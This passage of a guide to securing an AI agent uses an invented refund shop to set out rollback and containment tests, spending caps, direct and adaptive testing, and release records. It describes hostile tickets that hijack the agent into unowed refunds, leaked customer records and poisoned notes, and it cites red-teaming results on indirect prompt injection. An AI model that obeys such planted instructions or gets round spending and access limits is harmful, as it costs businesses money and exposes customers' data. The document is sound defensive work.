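Rollback restores an earlier state after something goes wrong. *Airlock* reports tests with LangGraph, a framework for building agents, in which the system returned to a checkpoint from before the fault and resumed. This stopped further faulty actions but preserved only 16 per cent of the healthy work. The system reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 actions in the outside world.

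Jarmak describes a way to avoid such repeats. Before making an outside call, the software permanently records the planned action and an identifier for it. Every retry uses the same identifier, so the payment service can return the first result instead of paying again. The shop's software should create the identifier from the order, not from the agent's request.

Rollback can't recall an email the shop has already sent, so each reply should go out last, after the checks on the refund and the note.

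### Containing output that has already spread

Other agents may use a faulty result before anyone notices the fault. *Airlock* presents a system in which each computer logs which agent read which output. When an alert identifies a faulty output, the system follows the logs to every agent and pending action that depends on it.

It can then respond in two ways. A full quarantine pauses all the affected work and blocks its outgoing actions. A selective cut searches for the least disruptive set of permissions that it can withdraw in time. At first it may hold back more work than necessary, but it releases the excess once every computer has confirmed the block.

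In one trial, language-model agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a calendar that contained a false booking. Across runs with Qwen, Gemma and three commercial models, the agents issued 135 wrong lamp commands and announcements after the alert when there was no containment. They issued none with either the full quarantine or the selective cut. When the false booking reached every meeting room, the full quarantine also stopped an assistant from answering any of six questions about the schedule. The selective cut withdrew only the assistant's protected actions, and the assistant answered five of the six correctly.

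A separate set of tests compared Airlock with the controls in LangGraph and in A2A, Google's system for connecting agents.

| Response to the alert | Runs with no further faulty action | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to a checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
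| Airlock, selective cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling only the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output. Airlock's two responses differed by an average of only 2.9 percentage points in matched runs, which could be chance, so the difference is less certain than the table suggests. The selective cut was clearly better when the fault spread heavily: it kept all the healthy work, while quarantine kept 54 per cent.

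Airlock acts only after an alert, and in these comparisons the experimenters supplied alerts that correctly identified the source. When the alert came late in the smart-home test described earlier, the median uncontained run had already issued seven wrong lamp commands. Airlock could prevent the remaining 13, but it couldn't repair the assistant's memory, and the assistant gave no correct answers in the late-alert runs. Airlock also assumes that attackers don't adapt to evade it. In a stress test with 63 sites, its central log fell 52 to 91 seconds behind. Only one of 22 overloaded runs avoided further faulty actions.

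The refund shop has a single agent and doesn't need all of this, but it could use the same kind of log. If staff discover on Thursday that a ticket from Monday was hostile, they could use a record of which runs loaded which version of the notes to find the refunds they need to check. The agent reads all of a night's tickets in the same context, so staff would have to suspect every action it took that night after reading the hostile ticket. If the harness started a fresh context for each ticket, they could narrow the search to that ticket and anything that used the notes it affected.

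### The refund template after these limits

The earlier estimate of $140,000 over seven nights assumed 40 tickets and one refund per ticket. A $1,000 cap on each run limits the loss to $1,000 a night, or $7,000 over seven nights, however many refunds each ticket gets and even if someone files 360 extra tickets.

The shop can also have a person review each new version of the notes before a run uses it. A hostile sentence from Monday's ticket then doesn't reach Tuesday's run, and the maximum loss falls to $1,000.

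| Limits in force | Maximum loss over seven nights | Amplification factor for money | Records exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, assuming 40 tickets and one refund per ticket | $140,000 | 280 | Up to 50,000 |
| $1,000 cap per run | $7,000 | 14 | Up to 50,000 |
| The cap and a review of the notes | $1,000 | 2 | Up to 50,000 |
| Both, with limits on lookups and email | $1,000 | 2 | Up to 40 |

The last row allows lookups only for customers with tickets in the run, and allows email only to the address on record for the customer who wrote the ticket. Someone without an account can't receive any email. But a customer who writes a hostile ticket could still get a reply containing the records of the other 39 people who wrote that night. Preventing that requires the stricter sequence rule described earlier, which gives the agent access to one customer at a time.

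Requiring approval above $100 doesn't reduce the $1,000 maximum, because the agent can still make ten refunds of $100 on different orders. It does catch a single large error, such as paying $300 instead of $30. The shop could also require approval once unapproved refunds reach a total of $400. They total $330 on an ordinary night, so staff would have no extra work. The most a run could refund without approval would fall to $400, although a careless approver could still let it reach $1,000.

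The $1,000 figure applies to a hostile ticket and assumes the review of the notes works. If an employee approves the hostile sentence out of habit, the maximum returns to $7,000. An altered template has the same effect, because it starts every run with the same bad instructions whatever the notes contain. A weekly cap of $4,000 would limit the loss in both cases and still cover the shop's usual refunds, which total $3,360 over seven ordinary nights.

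## Testing the limits and deciding whether to release

The loss figures for the refund template depend on every limit working. A limit can fail for ordinary reasons, such as someone setting it in the test system but forgetting the live one. The shop therefore has to test each limit before relying on the figures.

### Testing a limit without the model

A tester who runs the template on a hostile ticket and sees no overpayment has learned little about whether the cap works. The model may have ignored the ticket and never requested too much money, and the next model might follow the ticket instead.

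It is better to test the limit without the model, on the assumption that an attacker has already deceived it. A short program takes the agent's place, with the same credentials and route to the tools, and requests exactly what the limit should forbid. OpenAI similarly advises in its enterprise guide that a test should show the control working at the point where it applies, and should cover plausible ways round it as well as the intended route.

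The tester then has to check the payment ledger, the mail server's log and the database's access log to see what happened, because a gateway could return an error after the payment has gone through, and an agent could report a refusal that never took place.

In direct tests of the refund template's two caps, the tester could grant every approval automatically, because the worst-case estimate assumes a careless approver.

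| Limit | What the program requests | What the systems should show |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a night | Eleven refunds of $100 on different orders, the last two at the same moment | Ten refunds |
| The same cap after a crash | A $200 refund after a restart, with $900 already spent | A total of $900 |
| $4,000 a week | $1,000 on each of five nights | A total of $4,000 |
| Approval above $100 per order | Two refunds of $75 on one order | One refund, and one request waiting for staff |
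| Lookups | The record of a customer with no ticket that night | No record returned |
| Email | A reply to an address other than the one on record | No message sent |
| Notes | A new page that nobody has reviewed | The next run loads the last approved page |
| Expiry | A lookup with last night's credential | A refusal in the database's log |

Testers should also try each request through any other route to the same action. If the agent's payment credential works directly with the payment service, the agent can bypass the gateway, and the gateway's cap won't apply to those payments.

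The tests should also include an ordinary night, because a payment system that refused every refund would pass most of the tests in the table but be useless to the shop. All 12 normal refunds and all 40 replies should go through.

These tests need few repetitions, because a cap is ordinary software and normally treats the same request the same way. The main exception is timing. A faulty counter may only occasionally let two simultaneous requests exceed the cap, so the tester should send such pairs many times.

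### What 300 clean runs show

Complete runs with the model are still useful because they show how often a hostile ticket misleads the agent within the limits. A run counts as a failure if the agent pays a refund the shop doesn't owe or sends one customer's details to another.

Suppose the shop carries out 300 independent runs with hostile tickets and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

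(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is therefore about 1 per cent per run. For any clean series, it is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

At a 1 per cent failure rate, a template that met such a ticket every night would fail an average of about 3.65 times a year, with a roughly even chance of four or more failures in any one year. The shop would need about 1,100 clean runs to bring the bound below one failure a year. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent, or nearly six failures a year.

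The calculation also requires the runs to be independent. If the testers use 30 hostile tickets ten times each, and a given ticket nearly always has the same result, they have in effect run 30 tests, and the bound is about 9.5 per cent. They must also reset the notes page between runs, unless they are testing whether a hostile sentence lasts from one night to the next.

### Why the bound doesn't cover an adaptive attacker

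The 1 per cent applies only to hostile tickets chosen in the same way as the tested ones, and an attacker doesn't choose at random. Suppose that one ticket in 10,000 misleads the agent every time. A random sample of 300 would have a 97 per cent chance of containing none of these, and the shop would then record no failures. An attacker who found one by trial and error could use it every night and cause 365 failures a year instead of 3.65.

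Similarly, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that most of the twelve published defences mentioned earlier looked strong against fixed attacks but failed once attackers adapted. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a determined attacker will fail.

A public competition supports the same conclusion. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. The attempts averaged about 19,000 per model, so 300 test runs are a small sample by comparison. The underlying paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt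 Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, who had little reason to exaggerate such a result.

A model that is hijacked once in thousands of attempts isn't easy to hijack, but an attacker may need only one success. CAISI reports that the models differed sharply.

Neither result shows that a payment cap would fail as often. The twelve defences were meant to stop attackers from misleading a model, whereas a cap applies even if the model is misled. Someone could still find a way around the cap, so people who adapt their attacks should test the limits too. The shop would give them the design, show them the result of every attempt and let them change their approach. They should report the worst effect they achieved, because the percentage of successful attempts would depend mostly on how long they kept trying.

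### What reopens an assessment

An assessment applies to one combination of template, tools, credentials, model and trigger. A change to any of these reopens the assessment, but some earlier results usually remain valid.

Editing the template doesn't affect the caps, because the payment system never reads it. But an edit can change how often a hostile ticket works, so the shop has to repeat the complete runs. For example, if one added sentence told the agent to honour any promise made by a colleague, every customer could claim that a colleague had promised a refund.

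The routes have to be redrawn when a tool is added. A sixth tool would raise the refund agent's possible combinations from 26 to 57. An update to an existing tool can also require this. OpenAI gives the example of a read-only connector that gains the ability to write after an update, and advises blocking the new action until its owner has reviewed it.

Widening a credential is the easiest change to miss, since the template and the list of tools stay the same. Someone may give the shop's database role an extra permission for an unrelated project, and the agent gets it too. NIST warns that moving from old access keys to modern authorisation systems doesn't automatically narrow what a credential allows. An agent may also combine data from several sources. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity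 centre, raises as open questions how to judge the sensitivity of the combined data and whether the user may see the resulting answer.

OpenAI's release checklist calls for a new review when an agent gains tools, data access, autonomy or a new execution environment, but doesn't mention a change of model. A change of model should be on the list, because a newer model was the only change when Anthropic's incident agent found an unexpected route through Slack. If the harness always requests the latest version, the model can change without anyone at the shop editing anything.

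CAISI found that attacks that worked on more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. This suggests that a shop moving to a cheaper, weaker model should retry the attacks that worked on its previous one. If it moves to a stronger model, the old attacks will probably fail, but the shop will learn little about whether new ones would work.

A new trigger can multiply the loss. If refunds are capped at $1,000 per run, an hourly schedule would allow $24,000 a day, unless one counter covers all the runs. If every new ticket started a run, a stranger could start as many as they liked. If staff could start the template by hand, the shop would also have to consider a dishonest employee.

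### Pinning a template from a server or registry

A template hosted on someone else's server may change without the shop knowing. With version pinning, the harness runs only the exact version a reviewer approved. It usually checks the version with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the template's text. Changing a single letter produces a different code, and the harness then does not start the run.

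MCP's definition of a prompt has no field for a version number or a fingerprint, so the shop has to save the approved text and calculate the fingerprint itself. The simplest option is to run the saved copy and never fetch the template at night. If the harness fetches it each time, the server fills in the blanks before sending the text, so the fingerprint changes whenever the values do. Checking with fixed test values isn't enough, because a dishonest server could return clean text for those values and altered text for real ones.

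Two more features of the specification can mislead a reviewer. Model Context Protocol explains that a prompt can link to a document instead of including it. A fingerprint of the prompt then covers the link but not the document's contents, so the shop has to save the document too. A server may also offer users different prompts depending on their permissions, so a reviewer who signs in as an administrator might approve a template that the nightly run never receives.

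For a skill from a public registry, the fingerprint has to cover every file in the folder, including scripts, but it still won't cover anything a script downloads when it runs. OpenAI prefers skills that the organisation owns, with known reviewers and dependencies, to uncurated downloads. It considers scanning useful but not a substitute for enforced limits or for knowing where a skill came from.

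Pinning blocks good updates as well as bad ones, so someone has to review new versions. The reviewer compares the old and new text line by line, along with any scripts and linked documents, and then repeats the complete runs. Waiting a day or two before adopting an update also helps. The unauthorised version of Cline was available for about eight hours, so a company with a one-day delay would not have installed it. A delay works only if someone else discovers the problem first, and it would be a poor rule for urgent security fixes.

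Pinning the template doesn't pin its tools. If an outside company runs the email tool, it can change what the tool does without changing the template's fingerprint, so the limits on credentials and destinations have to cover that case.

### What OWASP and NIST ask for

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes widely used lists of software risks. In December 2025 it released a Top 10 for agentic applications, with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners (OWASP, 2025). The list has no category for chains of tools, because a harmful chain usually involves several of the listed risks. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the risks include misuse of legitimate tools, poisoned memory, and a supply-chain category that covers compromised prompts as well as compromised tools. A hostile ticket that reached the refund template's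 notes page and caused wrong refunds would involve at least three of the ten: a hijacked goal, poisoned memory and tool misuse.

OWASP says it designed the entries in response to real incidents, such as EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts led AI assistants to leak data. The list is therefore useful for checking whether a reviewer has overlooked a kind of attack. But the category definitions that TechRepublic reproduces contain no figures, so the shop can't use them to decide whether $1,000 is too much.

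In January, NIST asked about tool restrictions, approvals for consequential actions, and how controls hold up when the model or the tools change, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Its closest question to the subject of tool chains was how far anyone had managed to undo unwanted "trajectories (sequences of actions)". Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

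More specific guidance followed in October. By then, a September executive order had required federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and CAISI had become CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's role in developing guidelines and voluntary standards.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends giving agents only the access their tasks need, restricting the network addresses they can contact, and building ways to stop them quickly. It also recommends having people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them, using AI attackers only where a stray action couldn't harm critical systems. Its guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also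 apply to those that deploy them.

Its definition of an incident is too narrow for the refund shop. A "control incident" is a significant action that nobody instructed, and the document counts a prompt injection as an instruction. Unauthorised payments could therefore count if the agent made them on its own initiative, but not if a hostile ticket misled it. The shop loses the same money either way, so its own incident reports should cover both.

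*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) sets out ten principles for agents' identities and permissions. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and what an agent is allowed to do should be separate from what it decides to try. The direct tests of the refund template check that separation. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle.

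The January request, the technical controls in the October practices and Biometric Update's summary of the ten principles give no numerical limit. A single limit for every business would be hard to justify, since a loss that an airline would hardly notice could close a small shop. The principle of minimal access suggests starting from what the work normally needs and adding a margin. The refund shop's $1,000 cap is about twice the $480 of an ordinary night.

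### Who is responsible for what

Four parties can affect what the refund template does, and each controls something that the others can't.

| Party | What it should do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Template author | State which tools the template needs, keep outside text out of the instructions, and announce changes | Stop the agent from using other connected tools |
| Harness maker | Enforce tool lists and approval points, record every call, and provide a way to stop a run | Know which refunds the shop really owes |
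| Tool operator | Enforce caps, issue narrow credentials, and announce new actions before they become available | See what the agent read before it made a call |
| Deploying organisation | Choose the combination, estimate the worst case, test the limits, and accept or reject the remaining harm | Inspect everything that its suppliers run |

The same company may have several of these roles. The refund shop wrote its own template and runs its own gateway, but another company supplies the harness.

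According to OpenAI, a provider that runs the whole agent platform takes on more responsibilities, such as keeping customers' data separate and protecting the credentials it stores. The customer still decides who can start an agent, what the agent can access and when it needs approval. The customer also remains responsible for a connector on its own machines, even when a remote agent calls it.

OpenAI also states that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. As a provider, it has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion makes sense when tools are combined, because only the deploying organisation knows everything it has connected. In its January request, NIST asked what documentation the developers of models and components could give to the companies that build on them. The shop therefore can't assume that a supplier will tell it about a change, and needs to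 write that duty into the contract.

When a control is missing, someone also has to be assigned to deal with it. If the payment service limits only the size of each refund, the shop can build a gateway that caps the total refunded, or not release the template. It shouldn't record the cap as the payment service's responsibility and release the template without one.

### The release record for the refund template

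The person who signs off on the release should have the authority to accept the loss on the shop's behalf, which usually rules out the template's developer. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the October practices similarly require leadership's agreement before work starts or resumes.

The shop can probably bear the $1,000 that one hostile ticket could still cost. The possible leak of that night's customer records is harder to accept. A clothes shop might accept that risk for a short trial, but a pharmacy should refuse it until the agent can open only one customer's record at a time.

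The record also has to explain how to stop a run. OpenAI points out that ending a task doesn't cancel a credential that another service already holds, and that cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way. Staff therefore have to do both, and they should practise before the first live night. Even then, they will rarely save much of that night's money, because at one refund every ten seconds the agent can spend the $400 that needs no approval in under a minute. A quick stop mainly protects customers' records and the following nights.

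The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that, before restarting, operators should confirm that monitoring, logs, network restrictions and the means of shutting down all work.

The completed record could read as follows. The test results, like the rest of the example, are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release for 30 nights. Renew only if each ticket then has its own context and the agent can open only that customer's record. |
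| Approved version | The saved template, the named model version, five tools and one nightly schedule. The harness refuses any other template text. |
| Limits | Refunds of $1,000 a night and $4,000 a week. Staff approval above $100 per order, and for every refund that would take the night's unapproved total above $400. Lookups only for customers with tickets that night. Email only to the address on record for the ticket's writer. Staff review of each new notes page. |
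| Direct tests | The systems refused or held every forbidden request, and an ordinary night ran normally. |
| Complete runs | No failures in 300 runs with fixed hostile tickets, so the upper bound is about 1 per cent per run for tickets of that kind. |
| Adaptive tests | Two testers who knew the limits worked for five days. One got the agent to make four wrong refunds of $90, and the fifth waited for approval. Neither tester exceeded a limit. |
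| Remaining harm from one hostile ticket | Up to $1,000, and up to 40 customer records on a night with 40 tickets. |
| Remaining harm if the notes review fails or someone alters the saved template and its fingerprint | Up to $4,000 a week, and up to 40 records a night, until someone notices. |
| Owner | The head of customer service, who accepts this harm for the shop. The night duty manager can stop a run without asking. |
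| How to stop a run | 1. Pause the schedule and end the run. 2. Revoke the night's lookup, payment and email credentials. 3. Cancel waiting refunds and emails. 4. Restore the last approved notes page. 5. Check the payment ledger and mail log for anything that happened after the stop. |
| What reopens the assessment | Any change to the template, tools, credentials, model, schedule or limits, any wrong refund or disclosure, and the end of the 30 nights. |
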